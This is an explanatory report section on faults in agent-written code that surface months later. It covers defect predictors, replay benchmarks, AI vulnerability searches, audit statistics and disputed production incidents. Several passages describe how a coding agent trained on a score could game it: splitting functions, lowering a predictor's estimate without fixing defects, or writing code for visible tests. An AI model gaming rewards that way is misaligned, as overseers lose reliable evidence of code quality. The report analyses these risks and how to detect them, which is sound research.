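A score can predict faults in existing code and still be a bad reward. Jackson and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a model that splits code into artificially small functions to game a complexity metric. Suppose the metric penalises functions with more than ten branches, or points where the program can take different paths. The model could avoid the penalty by splitting a function with 12 branches into four functions with three each, but the program would still have the same 12 branches and the same defects.

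In the old code, complexity may have predicted faults because complicated functions tended to handle complicated problems. Splitting a function lowers its complexity score without making the problem any simpler. Some splits make code easier to understand, but the score would improve even for splits that don't.

Rewarding an agent for low predicted risk could even encourage the fault in the invented invoice example. The faulty version edits two files, and its predicted risk is 12%. Suppose a correct version must also edit the file that supplies exchange rates, which raises the sum to −1.5 and the predicted risk to 18%. If both versions pass the tests, the agent gets a higher reward for leaving out the conversion.

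CodeHealth, which rates files from 1 to 10 for how easy they are to maintain, shows how hard it is to know what would happen if somebody optimised a quality score. Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026), in *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, had AI systems review and fix 465 agent-written pull requests. Each extra point was associated with 3.5% to 6.1% fewer tokens, but the association disappeared when the researchers accounted for file size. They think unhealthy code uses more tokens partly because its files are larger, and conclude that refactoring needs to change the code's structure and size, not only the score. An agent that raised the score in some other way might not reduce token use at all.

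Even without training, choosing the lowest score exaggerates the benefit. Write the score as

score = true risk + error

If a team picks the lowest-scoring of several attempts, it tends to pick one with a low risk and also one whose risk the predictor has underestimated. If risk and error vary independently and roughly follow normal curves, the expected share of the improvement that is real is

Var(risk) / (Var(risk) + Var(error))

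When both vary equally, half of the apparent improvement is real. Training can do worse than choosing among ordinary attempts, because it can make the agent write kinds of code that were rare or absent in the predictor's data, and write more and more of whatever the predictor wrongly rates as safe.

None of the studies above trained an agent on a defect predictor, so it's unclear how serious the problem would be. A mild penalty for risky changes might also help, for example by discouraging unnecessary edits. But the more a predictor's score depends on file size and history rather than the fault itself, the more ways an agent has to improve the score without improving the code.

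### Keeping a predictor useful

Trainers can keep a second predictor out of the reward and use it only as a check. If the training predictor's average estimate falls from 12% to 6% while the second predictor's stays at 12%, the agent has probably learned to lower the first estimate without reducing defects. The two predictors should be trained on different labels or use different inputs, since predictors trained on the same bug reports may both fail to detect a missing currency conversion. If trainers repeatedly choose the checkpoint with the best score from the second predictor, they gradually optimize for that score too.

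They can also refit the predictor regularly on the current agent's code. Abreu and colleagues expect that their models may need periodic retraining even when no agent is trying to lower the score. But a refit after a week would label nearly all of the agent's changes with late faults as clean, and could train the predictor to treat the agent's latest way of lowering the score as safe. People could inspect a random sample of low-scoring changes to provide some labels sooner.

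The safest way to use a predictor is to score a change after the agent has finished it, then use the score to decide how much review the change gets. The agent is then not directly trained to lower the score, and the predictor only has to rank changes better than chance to save reviewers time. Training can still favor lower scores indirectly, for instance if trainers reward changes that merge without human review, or train the next model only on changes that scored low enough to pass. People may also respond to the score. Meta's tool shows authors why it blocked a change and how they could lower its score. They may respond by making the change safer, or they may lower the score without reducing the risk.

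A high score can bring the invoice change to a reviewer's attention on 1 March, but it doesn't identify the defect. Somebody still has to think of an invoice in two currencies and test the change with it.

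## Making late failures appear sooner

The invoice fault stayed hidden for 80 of the 93 days before it was reported because nobody had sent an invoice in two currencies. Researchers can shorten such waits in two ways. They can give an agent months of follow-up work at once, so that later requirements test its early decisions within hours, or they can search new code for faults without waiting for customers to run into them. The first method has mostly exposed broken behaviour rather than code that is hard to change. AI-led searches are finding security flaws that people had missed for decades. Both methods are expensive, and neither fully replaces real use.

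### Replaying months of changes in hours

In the earlier example of maintainability debt, an agent copied the currency rule into four files, and this became a problem in September, when the rule changed. In a replay, researchers give the agent the September task as soon as it finishes the first task, so it has to work with its own four copies.

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 such tasks from 68 Python projects. Each task starts from an old version of a project and targets a version that is, on average, 233 days and 71 commits later. One copy of the model, the "architect", checks which of the later version's tests still fail and writes at most five requirements. Another copy, the "programmer", then changes the code. They repeat this up to 20 times, and a mistake from an early round stays in the code unless the programmer fixes it in a later one.

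After each round, Chen and colleagues count the tests that the code c passes, n(c). They compare this with the starting code c₀ and the real later version c*:

- a(c) = (n(c) − n(c₀)) / (n(c*) − n(c₀)) if c passes at least as many tests as c₀
- a(c) = (n(c) − n(c₀)) / n(c₀) if it passes fewer

A score of 1 means that the agent has caught up with the later version, and −1 means that it has broken everything that worked. The overall score, EvoScore, is a weighted average over N rounds:

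e = Σ γⁱ a(cᵢ) / Σ γⁱ, summed over rounds i = 1 to N

With γ above 1, later rounds count more. Suppose the starting code passes 80 tests and the later version passes 100.

| Round | Tests passed by agent A | a | Tests passed by agent B | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 0.8 | 86 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 92 | 0.6 | 92 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 88 | 0.4 | 96 | 0.8 |

With γ = 1, agent A scores 0.60 and agent B 0.57. With γ = 2, A drops to 0.51 and B rises to 0.67, because A started fast but then broke things.

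Chen and colleagues tested 20 models from eight companies. Within each company, newer models always scored higher. But most models avoided regressions entirely in fewer than a quarter of the tasks, and only two, both versions of Claude Opus, did so in more than half. This is a demanding standard, because an agent that used all 20 rounds, with an independent 7% chance of a regression in each, would fail it on three quarters of its tasks. The programmer also wasn't allowed to run any tests, which real agents normally do before they finish. For 12 of the 20 models, regressions became more frequent in later rounds. This is weak evidence that early mistakes make later ones more likely, because 12 is barely more than half and the later rounds also contain the harder requirements.

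### Code that gets worse as it grows

SWE-CI starts from code that people designed, whereas *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) starts from an empty folder, so the agent makes every design decision. The benchmark has 36 problems with 196 stages in total. In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files for text. The second stage adds JavaScript and C++, the third requires searching by code structure, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that built Python's rules into the first version has to undo that work later. The agent sees a description of the required behaviour but never the tests, and each stage begins a new session, so it knows its earlier work only from the code.

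Besides correctness, Orlanski and colleagues measure two kinds of degradation. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in overgrown functions. Each function f gets a mass

mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

where CC is the number of independent paths through the function and SLOC is its number of lines. Erosion is the mass of all functions with CC above 10, divided by the mass of all functions. A program with one 100-line function of complexity 12 (mass 120) and four 25-line functions of complexity 3 (mass 15 each) has an erosion of 120/180, or 0.67. Splitting the large function into four small ones would lower this to zero, the same loophole as in other complexity metrics.

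| | Agents | 473 open-source projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Share of histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
| Typical rise in erosion per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |

The last row is weaker evidence against the agents than it appears. Each agent step adds a whole new feature, while each step in the open-source data covers the changes from one sampled commit to the next. The open-source projects also include mature programs with up to two million lines, where one change barely affects an average.

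None of the 15 models solved a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the stages. Each stage includes the tests from earlier stages, so one early mistake can make every later stage fail. When only each stage's new tests are counted, GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of the stages. Models released since then may well do better.

Orlanski and colleagues also told the models which bad habits to avoid. GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages it fully solved also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. In most of these experiments, the code still got worse from stage to stage. If erosion were the main reason later stages fail, halving it should have helped. The instructions may have hurt performance in some other way, but the result is a reason not to treat the erosion score as a measure of maintainability debt.

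### The same task from two starting points

An agent may fail a late task in these benchmarks because the earlier code was bad or simply because the task is hard. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates these causes by running each later task twice. Its benchmark, SWE-Maintain, contains 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. The agent does the second task once starting from the developers' first change and once starting from its own. The third task works the same way, with two inherited changes. The agent, the task and the hidden tests are identical in both runs, so any consistent difference in results comes from the inherited code.

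Pan and colleagues first replayed the developers' patches and kept only sequences in which the earlier tests still passed, except where a later change deliberately made a test obsolete. So if an earlier test fails during the experiment, the agent's code is responsible.

Five coding systems, each with two models, produced 1,996 pairs of runs. Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer new tasks when they started from their own code (95% interval 4.1 to 7.2), and all ten combinations of system and model did worse. On the first task, where both runs in a pair start from the same code, the own-code runs solved 1.8 points more, so chance is unlikely to explain the loss. The loss grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third.

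These figures don't measure whether the earlier work still functions. In the table, a run succeeds only if it passes the new tests and all the earlier ones.

| Condition of the agent's own starting code | Pairs | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's code | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 (−16.1 to −11.9) |
| Fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 (−24.5 to −19.3) |
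| Passes earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 (−0.9 to +5.5) |
| Passes them, and the next task isn't already solved | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 (−0.5 to +6.1) |

Two thirds of the time, the agent's own starting code already failed earlier tests. The agent couldn't see those tests and nobody asked it to repair the failures, so the 1.9% is not surprising. But the failures also interfered with new work. Judged on the new task alone, agents succeeded 7.6 percentage points less often in these cases. In the python-unidiff project, Claude Code had to read a patch from text. It split the text into lines without keeping the line endings, which failed the tests. In the next task, it found its faulty code and copied the method into another function.

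The last row applies to teams that merge only changes that pass their tests, and there the disadvantage disappears. Pan and colleagues conclude that the debt agents leave to later agents consists mainly of failing tests, and that agent code that passes the tests is as good a starting point as the developers' code. The second conclusion is slightly too strong. In the same 619 cases, agents solved the new task alone 1.1 points less often when they started from their own code, with an interval from 3.8 points less to 1.6 points more, so a small disadvantage is still possible.

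Code that passes its tests can also cause failures later. In parse-crontab, the agent had to make a program work under Python 3. The developers had defined the missing names once for the whole file, while the agent changed only the places that the task exercised. Both versions passed two rounds of tests. Code from later commits then relied on the shared names, and eight of ten tests failed with the agent's version. The replay is partly responsible, because the later code was written for the developers' version. In a real project, its author would probably have noticed that the names didn't exist.

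### Is it debt or just broken code?

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, reported the less reassuring finding that agents often solved fewer issues when working on agent-written code. They removed the bodies of some functions from real projects, had an agent rewrite them, and kept only rewrites that passed the existing tests. An agent then tried to solve the same real issue in both the rewritten code and the human original. It solved fewer issues in the rewritten code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, with a largest drop of 13.1 points. The average drop was 4 points for bug fixes and 8 for refactoring.

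Individual results are uncertain. On the smallest benchmark, GPT-5's drop of 12.5 points is a difference of two tasks out of 16. But across all the tests, there were 454 cases in which only one of the two versions led to success. In 64% of them that version was the human code, and a split this uneven is unlikely to be due to chance.

Patel and colleagues used older models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, and larger changes than SWE-Maintain, where the developers' median patch has 17 lines. Either difference could explain the disagreement. Memory could also explain it, because a model that saw a project's human-written code and its later fix during training may find it easier to apply that fix to the code it remembers. Pan and colleagues point out that their comparison would have had the same bias, yet they found no disadvantage in code that passed.

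The clearest warning sign in Patel and colleagues' data was a change in how the code checked its input or handled errors. With such a change, the odds that only the human version would succeed were 1.83 times as high (interval 1.15 to 2.92). In some cases, the original code stopped with an error when a value was missing, but the agent's version continued with an empty default. The loud and quiet ways of handling a missing exchange rate differ in the same way. A language model that reviewed the failures on agent-written code traced about a fifth of them directly to such a change, and most of the rest have no known cause.

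Standard complexity measures at the first step didn't predict which version would fail. Pan and colleagues also tested six properties of the agent's earlier changes, including size and complexity, and none was clearly linked to later failures. These results are a problem for studies that infer maintainability debt from code metrics, including one that has yet to report results.

Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, plan to have three models redo issue fixes that people made before 2021. The title sounds like a finding, but the paper is a registered report, which describes a study before the researchers carry it out. They will restore each project to its state before a fix, give the agent the issue, and compare its patch with the human one using code-analysis tools. To estimate the long-term effect, they will add up the differences:

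simulated metric at a release = observed metric + Σ (agent's fix − human fix), over the issues fixed so far

If each agent fix adds three more duplicated lines than the human one, the simulated project has 300 extra duplicated lines after 100 issues. But no agent has to work with those lines, because every fix starts from human code. The method therefore can't show an agent repeating its own mistake, as in python-unidiff, or one fix making the next harder, which is why Coppola and colleagues call it a first-order approximation. It could extend what researchers have already seen in live repositories by showing whether agents write code with worse metrics across many projects, but it couldn't show whether that code is harder to change.

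So far, the evidence suggests that most of the problems that appear within a few changes come from broken behaviour, much of which tests could catch. Broken behaviour calls for corrective maintenance and is not maintainability debt, though such debt may still exist. These experiments all measure how well another agent handles a short sequence of changes, and an agent may have little trouble with four copies of a rule that would take a person an afternoon to deal with. SWE-Maintain measures effort only by computing use. When agents succeeded from both starting points, they used about 3% more tokens on their own code, a difference that could be due to chance.

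### Searching for faults before users meet them

Active search looks for faults instead of waiting for a later task to expose them, as replay does. Fuzzers have done this on a large scale for years. By August 2023, Google's OSS-Fuzz service had helped find and fix more than 10,000 flaws in 1,000 projects, according to Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026). But an ordinary fuzzer looks for crashes, and the invoice program never crashes, so the fuzzer could run on it for years without reporting anything.

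A property-based test adds a rule that the output must obey for every generated input. The test catches a fault only if the faulty program breaks the rule. One rule that works here is that replacing an amount with its equivalent in another currency must not change the total. If 10 dollars are worth 9.09 euros, the faulty program gives 20 for 10 euros plus 10 dollars but 19.09 after the dollars are replaced with euros, so the test fails. A rule that the order of the lines must not change the total would miss the fault, because the program gives 20 in either order.

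The test also needs inputs that can trigger the fault. If the generator picks one of three currencies at random for each line of a two-line invoice, two thirds of the invoices will mix currencies, and the chance of generating ten in a row without a mix is about 1 in 59,000. A generator that picks one currency per invoice will never trigger the fault. Once somebody has written the right rule and the right generator, the lag falls from 93 days to less than a second.

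### What AI systems find in old code

Language models can read code and look for mismatches between what it does and what it should do, without needing a crash. Most of the striking results come from companies describing their own tools. ITPro's *AI discovers another decade-old security flaw* covers a Microsoft audit of parts of the Linux kernel. Hindustan Times' *AI Is Finding Bugs That Hackers Can Exploit. Get Ready for Bugmageddon* describes what Anthropic's model Mythos found in the operating system OpenBSD, and TechRadar's *One job where AI stepping up isn't such a problem* covers the security company AISLE's work on OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices with no vendor left to patch* (2026) gives the most detailed figures, on Forescout's search of ten TCP/IP stacks, the software that connects devices to a network.

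| Search | Findings | Age of the flaws | Candidates confirmed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Linux kernel | 59 bugs, 33 CVE numbers | Over 8 years on average, three over 20 | Not given | Two people for three months |
| Anthropic, OpenBSD | One old bug and several dozen other issues | 27 years for the old bug | Not given | About $20,000 of computing in two days |
| AISLE, OpenSSL | 12 security flaws | Some since 1998 | Not given | Not given |
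| Forescout, ten network stacks | 99 security flaws, 66 of them new | Not given | 99 of 312 | $1,200 to $2,300 for the models, about 90 hours |

Niels Provos wrote the code containing the 27-year-old bug during his PhD. He told the newspaper that he wondered when a human had last looked at the code.

Press reports pick the oldest flaws, so public records show the trend better. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 300,000 CVE records in *Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research*, a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed. They found that the number of disclosed flaws more than doubled in 2026, and that severe flaws that had survived for at least ten years were reported several times as often as before. TechSpot (2026) reports that the number of CVEs fixed per Linux kernel release rose from about 500 to more than 1,500 in version 7.2, and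 that AI tools caught most of the recent ones.

Finding such old flaws may raise average lags for a while, even if people now find new flaws sooner. Alexopoulos and colleagues expected fuzzers to have the same effect. AISLE's system also detected six other problems in OpenSSL before public disclosure, and TechRadar describes them as resolved before they affected users. This result is less dramatic but may be more relevant to coding agents.

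Many of the suspected flaws turn out to be harmless. Of Forescout's 312 candidates, 213 failed confirmation. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) examined 6,442 warnings from AI-based and traditional tools on 24 open-source projects and classified 5,896 (92%) as false. Small models can be even less accurate. *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) found very low accuracy in models such as Llama 3.1 running on a local server. By contrast, Microsoft (2026) reports that its tool found all 21 flaws that its researchers had planted in a test driver, with no false alarms, but planted flaws may be easier to recognise than natural ones.

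Much of the work lies in checking suspected flaws. Validation took 80 of Forescout's 90 hours, and computing cost between $12 and $23 per confirmed flaw. Neither figure includes building the system. Pesoli (2026) argues in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* that AI makes suspected flaws easy to find, while maintainers' time for reviewing and releasing fixes stays scarce. Consistent with this, Lbath and colleagues found no noticeable change in public records in the time from a report to its fix. PostgreSQL's developers postponed a release by three weeks because they had so many more bugs to fix.

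The largest claim comes from Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, which reports that its system NOVA found 14,090 vulnerabilities in 3,915 projects in two months, and that only 8% were of the kinds that fuzzers handle well. Most were faults like missing permission checks, which cause no visible failure. If that is right, AI search reaches many of the faults that fuzzing misses. But the claim is also the hardest to assess, because Unit 42 confirmed the findings with its own system and hasn't named any of the affected projects. Forescout's tools, by contrast, were best at finding memory errors and struggled with flaws in logic or design.

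TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes an alternative to finding flaws one by one. Anthropic's researchers used Claude to search 25 projects for code that outsiders could reach unnecessarily. OpenSSH, a program for logging in to other computers, now keeps about 20% of its code out of reach until users have proved who they are. This protects against undiscovered flaws in that code, but it produces no late label because nobody learns which changes were faulty.

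### Auditing a random sample

A search of the most suspicious changes finds more faults per hour, but it doesn't show how many faults an agent's work contains. For that, a team can pick changes at random and examine each one thoroughly, with fuzzers, property-based tests, AI tools and experienced reviewers. If the auditors check n changes, find faults in k of them and normally detect a share q of faulty changes, the estimated share of faulty changes is

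p = k / (n × q)

If auditors find 16 faults in 400 changes and q is 40%, then p is 16 / (400 × 0.4), or 10%. Auditing avoids the bias towards popular software because the auditors look equally hard at every change in the sample.

The weak point is q. A team can estimate it by planting faults, as Microsoft did, or by checking how many already known faults the auditors rediscover. Forescout's system found 33 of 82 known flaws, or 40%. A method from wildlife biology turns such an overlap into an estimate of the total, including the flaws that nobody has found:

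N = (flaws in the first search × flaws in the second) / flaws in both = 82 × 99 / 33 = 246

Together, the two searches found 148 different flaws, which would leave about 98 still hidden. That estimate is probably too low, because the formula assumes that finding a flaw once makes it no more likely to be found again. Forescout based its 32 scanning rules on earlier investigations, so its system was more likely to find the same kinds of flaw.

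Even a large audit may be too small to compare two agents. If auditors who detect 40% of faults found 16 in 400 changes by one agent and 24 in 400 by another, the estimated fault rates would be 10% and 15%, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The comparison would also be misleading if the second agent's faults were easier to detect.

### Replay and search as training rewards

Both methods could in principle produce a reward on the day of the attempt. For replay, the reward might be

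R = T + λF

where T is 1 if the attempt passes its own tests, F is the share of follow-up tasks that a fixed second agent completes on the resulting code, and λ sets how much the follow-ups count. An attempt with a missing conversion would lose out if one of the follow-up tasks was to add a report of sales by currency.

The first obstacle is cost. An average SlopCodeBench problem took GPT-5.5 about 33 minutes and cost about $8. A training method that compares eight attempts per problem would therefore spend about $66 at list prices each time it used a problem. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* notes that some trainers use cheaper substitutes even for a repository's ordinary tests because of the cost of running them. Chen and colleagues used more than 10 billion tokens on SWE-CI, or about five million per model per task if they ran every task once.

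The reward would also be noisy. If a follow-up task succeeds half the time, a trainer would need about 80 follow-up runs on one attempt's code to measure the success rate with a standard error of 5.6 points, the size of the average loss in SWE-Maintain. Training averages over many attempts, so it can use noisier scores, but learning from such a small effect would be slow. Checking whether earlier tests still pass takes far less compute, and Pan and colleagues' results suggest that it would catch most of the problem.

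An agent could also learn to prepare for the follow-up tasks instead of writing better code. In SWE-Maintain, agents did better on a new task if their earlier change had already touched the functions that task needed. Rewarding that success might encourage agents to edit extra functions in case later tasks need them, although training on tests alone can already make models rewrite correct code. Choosing the follow-up tasks at random from a large set would make such preparation less useful.

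Replaying a project's real history can expose an agent to information from later in that history. In SWE-CI, both the architect and the programmer can read the later version's tests, so an agent trained this way could learn to write code for those tests. SWE-Maintain hides its tests. Coppola and colleagues plan to block access to the project's later history, but they can't remove what a model memorised during training. Their 2021 cutoff keeps AI-written code out of the human baseline, but it makes memorisation a bigger problem because older code has had more time to enter the training data. Orlanski and colleagues avoided public histories by writing their own problems, which is one reason they have only 36. They have published these problems, so future models may have seen them too.

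Tools that search for flaws have a similar problem. Microsoft's tool found 96% of the confirmed security flaws from five years in one Windows component and 100% in another. If its models were trained on text about those flaws or their fixes, the tool would find a smaller share of the flaws in an agent's new code.

False alarms make raw search results a poor reward, since an agent would often lose points for sound code. A trainer could instead deduct points only when the tool produces an input that makes the program fail, which a computer can check automatically. This removes most false alarms but also misses real faults that the tool can't demonstrate. An agent trained this way could shift towards those faults, just as a reward given early may favour faults that surface late. Full searches are also too slow and expensive to run on every attempt. Some AI-based tools can take several days and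 cost up to $1,000 per project. Trainers could search a random sample of attempts more thoroughly and use the results to train a faster grader.

Some failures depend on facts outside the code. The bug that took down much of Fastly's network occurred only with a particular customer's valid configuration. The property-based test for invoices works only if somebody knows that one invoice can contain two currencies, and in the example, customers were the first to show this. Attackers also turn to the flaws that common tools miss once developers have fixed the ones those tools find.

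Trainers could measure how much of this real-world evidence the faster methods capture. Xia and Miller's data identifies lines that agents wrote in 2025 and developers later had to fix. A team could take that code as it was on the day it was merged, search it for faults and give agents follow-up tasks in it, using models whose training data ends before the fixes. If these methods exposed 60% of the faults that people later repaired, a same-day reward could replace roughly that share of the real-world evidence, at least for faults that surface within a year.

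## Using late evidence in evaluation and deployment decisions

By the time the customer reports the invoice fault on 2 June, the model that wrote the code may no longer be in use. The developers can still use the report to repair the program, search the model's other changes for the same mistake, and decide how closely to check its successor. Late evidence is less useful for choosing between two current models, because a fair comparison can take thousands of changes and half a year.

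### What a team can still decide

| Evidence arrives within | Decision it can support | What the decision requires |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | Roll the change back | Little or no later work depends on it |
| Weeks | Require more review, or restrict what the agent may do | The team still uses the agent |
| Months | Withdraw the model, or rescan the code it wrote | The team knows which code that is |
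| Any time, even after retirement | Add tests and training tasks for the successor | The successor could make the same mistake |

A rollback reinstalls the previous version of a program, so it can end a failure before anybody understands the cause. On 2 March, it would have removed the invoice change and perhaps a few others. By 2 June, it would also remove about 930 later changes if the team merges ten a day. The team could instead revert just the faulty commit, but if later code depends on it, writing a new fix may be easier.

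A few similar faults found within weeks can justify requiring a second reviewer for every change to payment code. They prove little about the agent's overall fault rate, but the rule is easy to introduce and lift. After a December 2025 outage in AWS, its cloud business, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use, according to The Stack. The Financial Times reported that Amazon's AI tool Kiro caused the outage, while Amazon, quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down*, blamed "misconfigured access controls" and user error. Mandatory peer review is a sensible precaution under either explanation.

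Withdrawing a model stops it from writing more faulty code but doesn't repair the code it has already written. Suppose again that 1,000 changes merged on 1 March contain 100 faults with a median lag of 90 days. On 2 June, about 49 are still hidden. If a search detects 40% of faults, rescanning the model's changes would find about 20 of these before a customer does. Searching only for sums that lack a currency conversion would take less work but would miss every other kind of fault.

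Rescanning all AI-written code can be a huge job. Xia and Miller cite a statement by Google that generative AI produces 75% of the company's new code. At such a company, a full rescan would cover most of the recent code, so the team needs a way to narrow the search to one model or one kind of task.

New tests have no deadline. An invoice in two currencies can expose the same mistake in a model that comes out three years later.

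### Records that outlast the model

Git stores each commit's author and date, but this isn't enough to reconstruct how an agent came to write it. Rahman and colleagues call the code in their study "agent-attributed" because they infer its origin from pull-request data, which doesn't prove who wrote each line. For later decisions, a team should save at least five things when it merges a change:

| Record | In the invoice example | Use after a bug report |
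|---|---|---|
| Model version | The checkpoint that wrote the change | Find its other changes |
| Agent settings | Its instructions, tools and permissions | Check whether the setup contributed |
| Task | The request and the code as it stood on 1 March | Give the same task to a newer model |
| Reviewer | The people and automated checks that approved it | Find out which checks missed the fault |
| Commit | The identifier of the merged change | Connect the bug report to the other records |

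A product name doesn't identify the model version, because a training loop like Cursor's could produce hundreds of checkpoints under the same name. The settings also matter because they may cause the fault. If an agent makes most of its mistakes when it lacks permission to run the program, the team can solve much of the problem by granting that permission, without replacing the model.

Many teams combine all the commits in a pull request into one when they merge it, which creates a new commit identifier. These teams have to save the new identifier, because git blame will return it when somebody traces the bug.

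Teams also have to keep the records for longer than defects stay hidden. If security flaws last as long as they did in the C and C++ programs that Alexopoulos and colleagues studied, a team that deletes its records after a year would lack them for about four fifths of the flaws that people eventually fix. Keeping them for ten years would cover about nine tenths. Even with the records, a company that rents a model from a developer can repeat the March task with the old checkpoint only if the developer still offers it.

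### What a staged release can catch

In a staged release, a team gives a new version to a small share of users or servers, then gradually extends it to everyone if nothing goes wrong. The small initial group limits the damage from faults that appear quickly, but gives rare faults fewer chances to appear. With the invoice program, 80 days passed before any customer sent an invoice in two currencies. If that is the average wait and all customers are equally likely to send one, a trial with 1% of them would take an average of 8,000 days, or about 22 years, to trigger the fault.

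Microsoft had a similar problem in November 2026, when Outlook and other services failed around the world. According to Hindustan Times' *Microsoft says bug undetected in data centres since July triggered worldwide outage*, Microsoft had released the faulty change in stages over several weeks. It then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) identifies three conditions that together triggered the defect on 12 November: maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams chat had moved to the affected servers, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft considers this combination normal, so the service would have handled it without the defect.

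Load tests had missed the problem because they used older machines with fewer processor cores, and the fault was worse on newer ones. As servers failed, the system sent their traffic to the remaining servers, which then failed too. Business Standard's *Over 80% of servers were down at peak of global outage* reports that more than 80% were unresponsive at the worst point.

The age of the change also slowed the repair. iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* quotes a Microsoft executive as saying that neither the normal rollback nor feature flags, which switch parts of a program on and off, could quickly undo the change. Engineers had to write an update that restored the old behaviour. They took each server out of service, restarted it, applied the update, restarted it again and put it back, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its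 major global outage happened*. The first servers received the update about 15 hours after the outage began.

### Why the change fail rate looks good

DORA, a long-running research programme on software delivery, publishes widely used measures of whether releases go well. In *DORA's software delivery performance metrics*, Harvey defines the change fail rate as the share of deployments that need immediate intervention, usually a rollback or an urgent fix. If a team deploys 300 times in March and nine of those deployments need immediate intervention, the rate is 3%. The invoice change isn't among the nine, and Microsoft's July change would also have counted as a success that month.

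DORA now also measures the deployment rework rate, the share of deployments that are unplanned and respond to a production incident. The invoice repair of 9 June would count only if the team treats one customer's wrong total as an incident. The consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) describes the measure more broadly, as unplanned work on anything the team had considered finished, which would include the repair. It considers that a worsening rework rate can be an early warning of unchecked AI-assisted development.

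But the June repair raises the rate for June. If the team switched to a better agent in May, the old agent's faults could make the new agent look bad. The team can avoid this by tracing each repair to the commit that introduced the fault, counting it against the model that wrote that commit, and comparing models on changes of the same age.

Harvey (2026), in *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics*, reports that speed and stability go together in most teams, and recommends small changes because they are easier to understand and to recover from. That advice is relevant to coding agents, some of which submit much larger pull requests than people do. The link between speed and stability doesn't show that having an agent write code faster makes a team more reliable, since well-run teams may be good at both. Harvey also reports that DORA has changed its definitions since its first study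 in 2014, so comparisons over time need care.

### Production incidents and their disputed causes

It is hard to find a production failure that everyone agrees came from AI-written code. The table compares the Microsoft outage with two incidents from early 2026 that reporters linked to AI.

| | Moonwell | Amazon's online store | Microsoft 365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change merged | Date not given | Date not given | Rollout began in July 2026 |
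| Failure began | 15 February 2026, when the change took effect | 5 March 2026 for the longest outage | 12 November 2026 |
| Response | Borrowing limit cut after four minutes, five-day wait to correct the price | Management review on 10 March | Services restored by 14 November |
| Role of AI | Claude named as co-author, blame disputed | Amazon denies that AI wrote any of the code involved | Microsoft says AI was not involved |

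Moonwell, a lending service that runs on blockchains, had a fault that closely resembles the one in the invoice example. One cbETH token was worth about 1.12 ether, or about $2,200. To get the dollar price, the program had to multiply 1.12 by the price of ether, but the new configuration skipped this step and valued the token at $1.12. Automated traders immediately repaid small debts in exchange for borrowers' tokens. This left Moonwell with $1.78 million in unpaid loans, according to Rekt's *Moonwell*, an account by anonymous authors.

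Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude* traces the error to a pull request co-authored by Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. Co-authorship doesn't prove that the model wrote the faulty part. Rekt says Claude made several small improvements to checks and tests and failed to notice the missing multiplication, but then concludes that Claude made the error. People and GitHub's Copilot had also reviewed the change. The security auditor who first blamed Claude later softened his criticism and said that even senior developers could have made the mistake, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*. A record of which lines the model had written could have settled whether it made the error.

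Moonwell could also have learned from November 2025, when it lost almost $3.7 million after mispricing a different token. A check that rejects absurd prices would have been an obvious response. But Mikko Ohtamaa, who examined the February pull request afterwards, found no such check in the tests or the live system.

In Amazon's case, people disagree even about whether AI-written code was involved. Four serious incidents hit its online store within a week, and one kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) recounts a Financial Times report that an internal document had named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in incidents since the third quarter of 2025, and that somebody deleted the reference before a meeting. Amazon replied that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that one,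 an engineer had followed bad advice that the tool took from an outdated internal wiki.

The two sides also disagree about the response. Fortune (2026) describes an email that reportedly required more senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes, but Amazon denies introducing new approval rules. Outsiders can't resolve either dispute without knowing who or what wrote the changes.

Surveys don't establish how common such failures are. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) covers a report suggesting that AI code has caused outages at four in five organisations. That figure is a share of organisations, not of code changes, so it can't show whether AI-written changes fail more often than human-written ones.

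None of these cases is a confirmed example of an agent's defect staying hidden for months. Moonwell's fault caused losses as soon as the change took effect, which made it easy to trace. Faults in agent-written code that surface after a year may be harder to attribute, so they are probably underrepresented in news reports.

### How many changes a comparison needs

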